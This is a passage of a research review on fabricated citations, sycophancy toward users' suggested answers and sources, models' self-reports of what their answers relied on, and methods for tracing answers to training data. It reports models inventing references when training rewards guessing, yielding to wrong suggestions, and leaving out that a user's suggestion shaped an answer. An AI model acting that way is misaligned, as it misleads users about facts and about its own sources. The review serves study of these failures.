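A model could answer "I don't know of a source". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, argues that models guess instead because developers train and test them in ways that reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance is worth making. If a wrong answer cost c points, the average score for guessing would be:

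p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of one point, a guess is worth making only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, it must be more than 75 per cent likely.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. It adds that human raters, whose preferences developers use in training, often favour confident answers. The tests mostly cover subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, so the habit of guessing they encourage would have to carry over to requests for references. But guessing is further encouraged when a model is asked for references, because a rater who doesn't look them up can't tell an invented one from a real one.

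Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this explanation on 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. He compared open models at several stages of training, from base models, which have had only pretraining, to versions with instruction tuning and later training. The fabrication rate was 4.8 per cent for the base models and 56.7 per cent for the later versions. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the later versions than in the base models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so the models weren't inventing references merely because they were writing more.

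Naboulsi then built a simple program that scored answers on surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It gave the later versions' answers the higher score 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations, and a careless rater might do the same.

However, Naboulsi's most specific prediction failed. The later training did not raise fabrication most on the questions where the incentive to invent a source was strongest. The study was too small to rule out this pattern, but he concludes only that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven. A model that had simply learned to do as users ask would also supply references on request, even if it had to invent them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changed with it.

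Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the later training mainly affects whether a model offers references at all. The researchers required every model to fill in a fixed list, so even a base model had to produce references. The base and instruction-tuned versions of one Qwen3 model did about equally badly. In lists of 15 references, the base version got 2.3 per cent fully right and the instruction-tuned version got 3.1 per cent.

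The wording of a request can also force a model to guess. Naser told his models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model with only three such papers to cite would have to break one instruction or the other. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano gave at most about half as many references as the other models and had the two lowest failure rates. In another part of the study, Naser told the models not to cite anything, so the absence of invented references there is very weak evidence for his claim that models invent them only when asked for references.

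### Telling invented references from real ones

Models often contain some sign that they are inventing a reference. Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, found one by asking models further questions about the works they had cited, without looking anything up. GPT-4 and other models often named the right authors for real works but gave inconsistent author lists for invented ones. If a user asks several times, in new conversations, who wrote the article on the Velm bridge, the model might name Hartley once and two other people after that. We would expect this from the product of probabilities, because a well-learned reference concentrates the probability on one set of authors, while an invented title leaves it spread over many.

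Naser found the same pattern by repeating the original request three times. References that appeared in only one of the three answers matched a real paper 28.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for those that appeared in at least two. The pattern also held across different models. Only 16.5 per cent of the titles that a single model produced were real, but the figure rose to 95.6 per cent for titles that three or more models produced.

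Repetition may be a weaker test for better models. Mobini and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 twice on each paper, once at each level of effort. Going by their figures, about 89 per cent of the references that appeared in both lists were verified, compared with roughly 72 per cent of those that appeared only in the low-effort list. A user who discarded every reference the model didn't repeat would therefore lose many good sources, and probably the less famous ones. A false reference can also pass the test if the model has learned it firmly, for instance because the same error appears on many websites.

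The text of a reference also gives some clues. In Naser's data, only 5 per cent of the references that failed his check used "et al.", compared with 22 per cent of the others, and the failed references tended to name fewer authors. A program that used 27 such features, without consulting a database, scored 0.83 on average when he tested it on references from models it had not been trained on. The score is the probability that the program rates a random failed reference as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

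Chen and colleagues fed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct its own finished references and trained linear probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, to detect from the model's activations whether a given part of a reference was wrong. On references from new topics, the probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the same scale. But a probe trained to detect wrong authors was close to useless for detecting wrong titles, and the same was true of every other pair of parts. The model therefore doesn't appear to have one general signal for fabrication, at least not one that such a probe can find. Chen and colleagues also identified small sets of neurons (individual units in the network) linked to errors in each part. Amplifying these neurons produced more errors and suppressing them produced fewer, so they seem to affect what the model writes.

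A model's tone gives readers little indication of whether its answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which covers factual questions rather than references, found that 75 per cent of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40 per cent, so the wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

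Visible signs of checking are no more reliable. Mobini and colleagues scored GPT-5.5's summaries of its own reasoning on how much caution they showed and how much attention they gave to whether each work existed. At the same level of effort, summaries that scored higher did not come with more verifiable references. Harder subjects may have made the model both more cautious and less accurate, which would hide any benefit.

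Looking a reference up is still the most direct test, and a model with the right tool can do it. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that checks whether a web address works and whether the Wayback Machine has a copy. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same check but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

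## How the user's expectations change the reported source

Users often reveal the answer they expect when they ask for a source. Someone who writes "The Velm bridge opened in 1931, and I think that's from the Gazette, can you confirm?" has supplied a date and a source, and the model's answer depends on those words as well as on its weights. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user appears to believe or want. It can change the fact the model states, the source it names, or its account of how it reached the answer.

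### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

After pretraining, developers commonly train a model on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. A rater can easily see whether an answer agrees with the user, but may have to look things up to check whether it is true. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains that agreement therefore tends to correlate with perceived quality, so training on preferences comes to reward agreement.

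Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose that raters who compare two otherwise equal answers choose the one that agrees with the user 60 per cent of the time. Reward models usually get their scores r from this formula:

p(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The agreeing answer then scores about 0.41 higher. RLHF usually also penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the training worked perfectly, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to:

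old probability × exp(r / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by about 58, so a model that used to agree half the time will agree 98 per cent of the time. Real training falls short of this ideal and rewards many other things, but the calculation shows how a mild bias in the raters could become a strong bias in the model. The cause is hard to identify because the bias comes from the raters and most of its growth comes from the optimisation. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), earlier studies often left it unclear which of the two was responsible.

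In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. The models were asked about personal choices, such as whether Luna is the better name for a cat, with and without the statement "I've settled on Luna". In all four sets of models, later training increased the extra agreement that such a statement produced. The sharpest rise was in OLMo 3.1 32B, where training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers strengthened an existing tendency, raising the extra agreement from 19 percentage points to 42.

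### When the user insists on a citation

No published experiment seems to test what happens when a user keeps insisting on a source after a model has answered that it has none. The closest evidence concerns a single request, so any conclusion about repeated insistence is an inference.

As the previous section described, asking for citations made models invent more of them, partly because training rewards guessing. In Naboulsi's study, models with instruction tuning or later training invented at least one citation in an estimated 34 per cent of answers when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also asked for at least two citations, the figure rose to 74 per cent. Three of the four base models invented fewer citations when asked for them. The fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 48 to 72 per cent, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

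A user can also make models cite sources less often by seeming willing to accept an answer without one. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68 to 32 per cent across all the models in the main experiment. These were all open models with at most 72 billion weights, so the figures may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

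If the model has said it knows of no article on the Velm bridge and the user replies, "There must be one. Give me the reference," the model becomes much more likely to give a reference than to refuse again. But the user has added no information about who wrote on the bridge, so the reply doesn't make any one author or title stand out. Users are also most likely to insist when the model has no well-learned reference to offer, which is when it is most likely to invent one. A reference given only after the user insists therefore probably deserves less trust than one given at the first request.

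Emotional pressure may matter less than the demand itself. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open models factual questions along with a user's opinion. Some prompts added "Do not let me down with a wrong answer", and others told the model that it didn't necessarily have to be accurate. Accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points between the two. However, the first prompt asks for accuracy, whereas a user who insists on a citation is asking for something the model may not have.

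Users can also ask for the kind of source a model has learned least well. Naser requested "recent and influential" references in some prompts and "seminal and foundational" ones in others. All ten models failed more often on the recent ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Only the direction of this result is safe to use, because the failure rates he gives for the two wordings, 74 and 55 per cent, are both well above the overall rate of 42 per cent that his totals imply.

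### When the user names the wrong source

Suppose a model learned the bridge's date from the blog post and the user asks, "You got that from the council's website, right?" No experiment seems to have directly tested how such a question affects the source the model reports, either. The closest experiments gave models a poem and named the wrong poet as its author.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 15 famous poems and first checked that each model could name the poet when asked directly. When the user then credited a poem to someone else, the models sometimes repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet. Ranaldi and Pucci (2023), in *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, put the mistake at the start of the request. They combined ten poems with 60 wrong authors to make 600 prompts that asked the model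 to describe "this" poem by the wrong author, and counted an answer as sycophantic if it kept the wrong name. This count misses some failures, because in one of their examples GPT-3.5 avoided the mistake only by discussing a different poem.

In both experiments the user assumed the wrong author and didn't ask for confirmation. A more important difference is that the models, or at least those Sharma and colleagues tested, could identify who wrote the poems. A model usually can't identify where it learned a date, so the user's suggestion should sway it more easily.

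Figures in *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) support this inference. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, trivia questions with a wrong answer suggested by the user, and checked whether the model would have given that answer without the suggestion. The suggestion caused a wrong answer on 37 of the 341 questions that the model could answer by itself (11 per cent), and on 58 of the 121 that it couldn't (48 per cent).

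A false confirmation may also be hard to catch, because the council's website may well give 1931 even if the model learned the date elsewhere. If the system stores notes about the user, a source the user named in an earlier conversation can also influence the answer. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which a stored preference for crediting a quotation to Einstein misled the model in a later answer.

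### When the user's suggestion is the source

If a user says that a bridge opened in 1931 and gets the same date back from the model, the user may have supplied the answer. Zhou and colleagues test for this by asking the question once with the suggestion and four times without it, then counting how many of the four answers match the suggestion.

| Answer given with the suggestion | Matching answers without it | Classification |
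|---|---|---|
| Matches the suggestion | 0 or 1 | Influential |
| Matches the suggestion | 2 | Not scored |
| Matches the suggestion | 3 or 4 | Not influential |
| Does not match | Any number | Not influential |

Suppose the user writes, "I think the answer is 1931, but I'm really not sure", and the model answers 1931. Asked four times without the suggestion, it answers 1913, 1913, 1931 and 1913. Only one of these answers is 1931, so the suggestion influenced the model, and it should credit the user. If three of the four had been 1931, the model would probably have said 1931 anyway and should not credit the user. The result doesn't depend on whether 1931 is correct. Like the deletion method in the opening section, the test measures dependence by removing something, but it compares whole answers instead of probabilities.

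Self-attribution is a model's own statement of what its answer depended on. Zhou and colleagues told each model to end with a line beginning "RELIED ON:" that named any supplied information the answer depended on, or said "none". A model can fail by omitting an influential suggestion or by crediting one that made no difference. Balanced accuracy gives the two errors equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited)

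Claude Opus 5.5, for example, credited the user for 10 per cent of the suggestions that influenced it and left 98 per cent of the other suggestions uncredited, so it scores ½ × (0.10 + 0.98) = 0.54. A model that always credited the user, never did so, or decided at random would score 0.50.

One study tested eleven leading models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, with right and wrong suggestions. When a suggestion influenced an answer, nine of the models credited it only 1 to 31 per cent of the time. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, did so more often but also credited many suggestions that had made no difference.

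| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Other suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Wrong suggestions rarely swayed these models. Depending on the model, they did so in 0.6 to 5.9 per cent of cases on trivia and 3.1 to 11.8 per cent on misconceptions. A leading model will therefore not often repeat a user's mistake, but when it does, the answer will usually give no sign that the mistake came from the user.

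The failure doesn't look like a general inability to report influence. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8 per cent of the user suggestions that influenced its answers. When the same kind of answer appeared as an answer key in the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the conversation), the model credited 92 per cent of the keys that influenced it and none of those that didn't. GPT-5 credited none of its influential answer keys, though there were only eight.

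The omissions matter because people reasonably take agreement as evidence. Suppose a user is 60 per cent sure of 1931 and believes that the model would output 1931 nine times in ten if that were right and one time in ten if it were wrong. If the model agrees, Bayes' rule raises the user's confidence to 93 per cent. But if the model would have repeated any date the user suggested, its agreement is not evidence and the user should stay at 60 per cent. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes this argument about examples that a chatbot selects to fit the user's belief. Even a user with no bias towards their own opinion will go wrong if they assume that the model's evidence is independent of what they told it.

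#### Admitting influence in the reasoning but not in the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but training a model to report an influence in its reasoning does not necessarily make it report that influence in the answer. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples where, if a suggestion had been influential, they added a sentence to the reasoning stating that the suggestion was shaping the answer. The trained model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50, or chance, in the final answer, which is the part the user sees.

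The training examples still ended with the model's original attribution line, which was usually "none", so the training might have taught the model to write "none". Leaving that line out of the training loss made almost no difference, with scores of 0.73 and 0.50. The result comes from one small model, so it doesn't show that leading models have the same gap.

#### Training the final answer directly

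Zhou and colleagues then trained the model on corrected attribution lines, using a method they call CREDIT. They kept the reasoning and answer from the model's own responses and replaced only the final attribution line with one that matched the result of the removal test. In the bridge example, the new line would credit the user's suggestion of 1931 and add "I would not have given this answer without it". The labels come from running the model again, so nobody has to write them by hand.

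On a test of 105 trivia questions, this training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Three other open models reached between 0.85 and 0.90. Training on the same lines in shuffled order left Qwen3-8B at chance, so the improvement did not come from learning the format alone. Telling the untrained model to name only information that had changed its answer barely helped (0.51). On the larger set used for the leading models, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.79, higher than any of them.

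The headline figures slightly overstate how well the method works. A rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches their suggestion scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely arrive at a wrong suggestion by themselves. That rule is useless to the user, who can already see whether the answer matches. On a harder test that covers only answers that agree with the user, the rule scores 0.50 by definition, and the three main trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.82. This gain is real but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

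CREDIT also works mainly for the kinds of information included in its training. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone, its balanced accuracy on results from a search tool fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Training on suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and other models' answers together fixed this. It also helped somewhat with untrained kinds, such as a user who claims to be a professor, but hardly helped with notes in the system prompt. When two pieces of information pointed to different answers, the trained Qwen models credited another AI's answer in only 8 or 9 per cent of the cases where it had influenced their own.

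The training changed what the model reported but barely changed its sycophancy. A wrong suggestion turned 19 per cent of Qwen3-8B's right answers wrong before the training and 18 per cent afterwards. The line "RELIED ON: none" also does not prove that the answer came from the weights. In 32 of a sample of 50 omissions, the model presented an answer taken from the context as its own knowledge. Even when "none" is accurate, the reader has no document to consult. For a single important question, a user can get better evidence by opening a new conversation and asking several times without mentioning the date.

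### Who makes the claim, and how they put it

A claim that seems to come from a reliable source can sway a model more than the same claim from the user. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models on trivia questions that they had answered correctly. Adding the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", with a wrong answer in place of X, reversed between 45 and 88 per cent of the right answers in every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. The note names no source, so the word "verified" seems to account for most of the effect, and more hedged wordings had less effect. In most of the models, the note had more effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

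Kumar and Chopra also looked for the two kinds of deference inside the open models. They averaged a model's activations on prompts with the source's note, subtracted the average for prompts without it, and treated the difference as a "source direction". They made a "user direction" in the same way. They then removed one direction at a time from the model's activations and measured how its answers changed. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. Two other families of models showed the same pattern, but in OLMo-2 they could not separate the effects. Training a model not to give in to users may therefore leave it just as likely to give in to a page that carries its own "verified" label.

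Seo and colleagues got a somewhat different result when they tried 21 ways of presenting an opinion. Whether the user claimed to be an expert made little difference. The user's apparent confidence and whether the opinion came from someone else mattered more, which fits Kumar and Chopra's findings. The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered accuracy by 29 points when X was wrong. The next strongest, an opinion from an unnamed expert, lowered it by 16. Seo and colleagues attribute the 29-point drop to presenting the opinion as shared with the model. But the wording also asks what "we" think just after stating it, so a model that replies X has arguably answered the question.

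The wording of a question also affects how often models agree with the user. Parikh asked 106 models to confirm personal choices, ending the question with either "right?" or "maybe?", as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" The hesitant ending drew more agreement in 103 of them, by 27 points on average. Many newer models agreed less when the user wrote "right?" than when the user asked the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", while some of the oldest agreed slightly more. The models that resisted "right?" seem to be reacting to that phrase rather than to leading questions in general, since 105 of the 106 models, including the ones that resisted it most, agreed more after "I've settled on Luna".

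Seo and colleagues found that hesitancy had the opposite effect, with "I am not very sure that the answer is X" being the least persuasive wording they tested. The tasks probably explain the difference. A model can say yes to "maybe?" if Luna is just a decent name, but on a factual question, the user's doubt is a reason to give their answer less weight.

Neither study included questions about sources. If the results carry over, a newer model might be swayed by "I've always assumed that came from the council's website. Did it?" but not by "You got that from the council's website, right?" However, Parikh's questions had no right answers, and the scoring could not distinguish a "no" from a refusal to choose, so this prediction would need testing.

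### Is agreeing with the user reasonable?

It may be sensible for a model to change its answer when a user disagrees, because users often have information that the model lacks. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia experiment, Qwen3-8B corrected 77 per cent of its wrong answers after a correct suggestion, and changed 19 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones after a wrong suggestion.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) develop this reply in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* In their view, models revise their answers based on whatever appears in the context, and sycophancy on factual questions occurs when they give too much weight to a user's unsupported claim. They tested four leading models on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, adding a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models also switched to the wrong option when the claim came from other people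 and sources, and did so more often when the source's stated record was better. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, the models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's option.

They also told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions, which is hard to explain if the model is trying to please someone in the conversation. Training on approval could still be the cause, because a model that learned to agree because raters liked agreement could easily keep doing so when no user is watching. Shapira and colleagues also found that an unsupported claim was more persuasive when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the user does seem to have some extra influence.

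Models that resist users also tend to resist good evidence. In a test where half the claims were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21 per cent of the time and a trustworthy source's 27 per cent of the time, while the figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78 and 98 per cent. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates, as did removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, so a model that looks less sycophantic may just be less likely to change its answer, even when a trustworthy source contradicts it.

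This seems to conflict with Kumar and Chopra's finding that deference to sources and agreement with users are partly separate inside a model. But removing their source direction from Qwen3.5 also reduced agreement with the user by 17 points, so the separation was incomplete. Models may well have some mechanisms for accepting any claim in the context and others that respond to who made it. The two papers used different models and interventions, and neither rules this out.

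Distinguishing reasonable updating from sycophancy requires a standard for how much the model should have updated. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule as that standard, comparing the probability a model assigns to a claim after seeing evidence with the probability the rule prescribes. Sycophancy increased the error when a model had already updated too much, but usually reduced it when the model had updated too little. This reduction occurred only because the social pressure happened to push in the right direction, so better answers under pressure do not prove better reasoning.

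The reply is a much better defence of changing a fact than of changing a source. A user who insists on a citation gives the model almost no evidence about which articles exist. If the user names the council's website, that is some evidence that the website has the date, but hardly any that it was in the training data. And if the user's suggestion changed the answer, the user needs to know, even if the model was right to accept it. Otherwise they may count their own opinion as a second, independent source.

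### Sycophancy studies without users

The word "sycophancy" implies an attempt to win someone's approval, but most of these experiments involve no one whose approval the model could win. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found no study that asked people whether they perceived the answers as sycophantic. Only one study used human raters, and they judged the model's overall performance. The paper recommends a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that leave out human perception.

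The studies they reviewed date from 2022 to 2024, but the criticism also applies to the newer experiments described here, in which the "user" is a sentence the researchers inserted into a prompt. Removal tests can still show that such a sentence changed an answer, but not how often real users insist on citations or suggest sources, or how people interpret the replies. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether users act on attribution lines, and they warn that some may take "RELIED ON: none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge.

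## Tracing an answer to training documents from outside the model

A developer who can't rely on a model's own account of its sources can search the training data instead. Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples produced an output. The three main families of methods all return a list of documents, but each uses a different criterion for including a document.

| Method | What it needs | What it does | What it returns |
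|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Weights, training data, question and answer | Estimates how the loss on the answer would change if a document counted for less in training | Possible causal sources |
| Text search | Training data, question and answer | Compares words or meanings | Possible supporting sources |
| Verbatim matching | Training data and answer | Looks up exact phrases | Documents that share wording with the answer |

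### Estimating a document's influence

The direct way to find out whether the newspaper report caused a model to answer that the Velm bridge opened in 1931 is to retrain the model without the report. That takes a full training run for every document tested. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model by asking what would happen if the document counted very slightly less. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score of a training document z for an answer q as:

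influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the loss on the document and on the answer. H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the average training loss for each weight changes when any weight changes. Multiplying the document's gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives an estimate of how far the document would move the weights, given that the rest of the training data resists some changes more than others. The raised T means that the program multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely. (Some papers put a minus sign in front because they measure the change in loss.) The program repeats the calculation for each document and sorts the scores.

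If we leave H out of the two-weight model from the section on training, documents A and B each score +0.5 for the answer "1931" before training, when each year has a probability of 50 per cent. C, the forum post, scores −0.5. Once the probability of 1931 has reached 99 per cent, A and B score only +0.0002 each, while C scores about −0.02. The scores of A and B, the two documents that state the date, fall almost to zero because the model has almost nothing left to learn from them, a problem researchers call saturation.

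H is harder to handle in practice. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 quintillion entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Some methods leave H out and compare only gradients. K-FAC approximates H one layer of the network at a time, using much smaller tables. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used a refined version, EK-FAC, in the first application of influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights. The method still required so much computation that the study was limited to models smaller than the assistant whose answers it examined.

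The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. This is usually false for neural networks. It is false even for the two-weight model. Raising both scores by the same amount changes no probability, so the loss is flat in that direction and H has no inverse. Researchers can adjust H so that it has an inverse, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the usual adjustments make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing a document.

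They therefore checked the method by training small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern. In cases where only the model trained with them had learned the fact or pattern, they tested whether influence scores would pick out those sentences. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern itself. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several less encouraging studies, in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers filtered or reweighted a language model's data.

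### Searching for the content or the wording

Text search does not use the model. A standard program, BM25, takes the question and answer as its query and scores each document by the words it shares with them, giving rare words more weight. "Velm" would count far more than "opened". Newer programs convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "carried its first traffic in 1931" can match a question about when the bridge opened. Either kind would probably rank A, B and C highly, even though C gives the wrong year, because C uses most of the same words.

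Verbatim matching is stricter. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares an answer with the full training data of the OLMo models, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system uses an index that sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it. This places all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so a program can find them much as a person finds a word in a dictionary.

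OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeping each stretch within a single sentence. It keeps those with the most unusual combinations of tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents, and uses BM25 to rank the documents by similarity to the whole conversation. The search took 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

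In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the system shows pages containing the same words, usually with a web address, so the reader can judge them. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer, or even as support for it. For example, "The Velm bridge opened in" would match both the forum post and the newspaper.

Searching for matching text can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name, but beyond 15 tokens it fell far behind a method designed for the purpose. Each new name broke the code into short pieces that also appeared in many other documents.

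Exact wording in an answer need not come from a training document with that wording. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) removed passages from the training data and found that models could still complete some of them word for word, including a list of dates in December and a list of American presidents with their terms of office. A model can continue the dates by counting and can learn the presidents from lists in other formats. The result matters less for distinctive prose.

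### When influential documents don't state the fact

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark for fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. They fine-tuned Google's mT5 model on sentences from Wikipedia. They kept the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and presumed it had learned them from the sentences that stated them. Each tracing method had to find those sentences in a small pool that also contained the top 100 results from a BM25 search, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random ones.

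The benchmark scores a method by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct document. Scores here run from 0 to 100. BM25 scored 77.6 without using the model. TracIn, which multiplies the gradients of the answer and the training example at several points in training and adds up the products, scored 48.6 on the fine-tuned model. The best combination of model-based methods reached 67.7.

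The result was partly due to the test. Wikipedia sentences share names and phrases with the questions, which helps BM25, and mT5 had already seen much of the same information in pretraining, which weakens the gradients. Akyürek and colleagues therefore made a second dataset about invented entities, each of which appeared under different names, such as "4-entity" and "IV-entity". On this dataset, TracIn scored 100 and BM25 scored 87.7. Gradient methods can evidently trace facts when a few documents teach something entirely new in varied wording, but conditions in ordinary pretraining are usually less favorable.

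The small pool of candidates also made the task easier. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, reran a gradient method called TRAK with 300 wrong candidates per fact and got a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the method had to search all 19.6 million sentences, the score fell to 0.001.

They built their own method, TrackStar, for that scale. It compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects it with an approximation of H, and scales all the gradients to the same length so that long passages don't dominate. They pretrained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and searched all of it for 5,415 facts.

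To judge the results, they first had a separate model check whether a passage stated the fact. They then gave the 8-billion-weight model one more training step on the passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (embedding search) | 82.6% | +0.54% |
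| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. BM25's mistakes don't fully explain the difference. In a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

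Chang and colleagues looked at what these passages contained. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a Californian professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The name alone may have made an Ethiopian city likely. A question about a man's native language led to a passage that gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which the model could guess Dutch. When the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" was English, one high-ranking passage was a website notice that repeatedly used the word "English". For the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, the top result was an irrelevant podcast about comics.

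The first two passages could well be partial causes of the answers, though neither states the fact. The podcast is probably noise. A reader who sees only the ranking cannot tell a partial cause from noise, and none of the passages would be a good citation.

The 2.11 per cent needs some caution, however, because the second test favours TrackStar, whose score is an estimate of what one more training step would do. The test also doesn't measure what the model learned from a passage the first time. If the model learned a date thoroughly from a newspaper report, another training step on that report will change little, whereas a step on a passage about similar names may still have some effect. The figures show that supporting a fact and changing the model are different things, but they don't show that the supporting passages were unimportant in training.

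The passages that influence an answer and those that support it overlap more in better models. TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher as Chang and colleagues increased the number of weights and the amount of training, perhaps because larger models learn more from direct statements and guess less from names. But even in models with 7 and 35 billion weights, an earlier study cited by Sindlinger and colleagues found documents supporting the answer among the 500 most influential only 30 to 55 per cent of the time.

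### Invented articles and misleading near-copies

Text search has the opposite weakness, because it can return a document on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) designed a benchmark called FakeWiki to test for this. They had three language models write encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, then removed near-duplicates and anything that seemed real, leaving 3,537 articles. They then continued pretraining nine open models, with 1.1 billion to 8 billion weights, on the articles and variants of them.

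Some variants paraphrase an article, and others place its key facts in a new setting. Both count as correct sources. Misleading variants, called anti-documents, keep the article's subject, style and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed for the answer. An anti-document for the newspaper report on the Velm bridge might describe the same ceremony and crowd but leave out the year.

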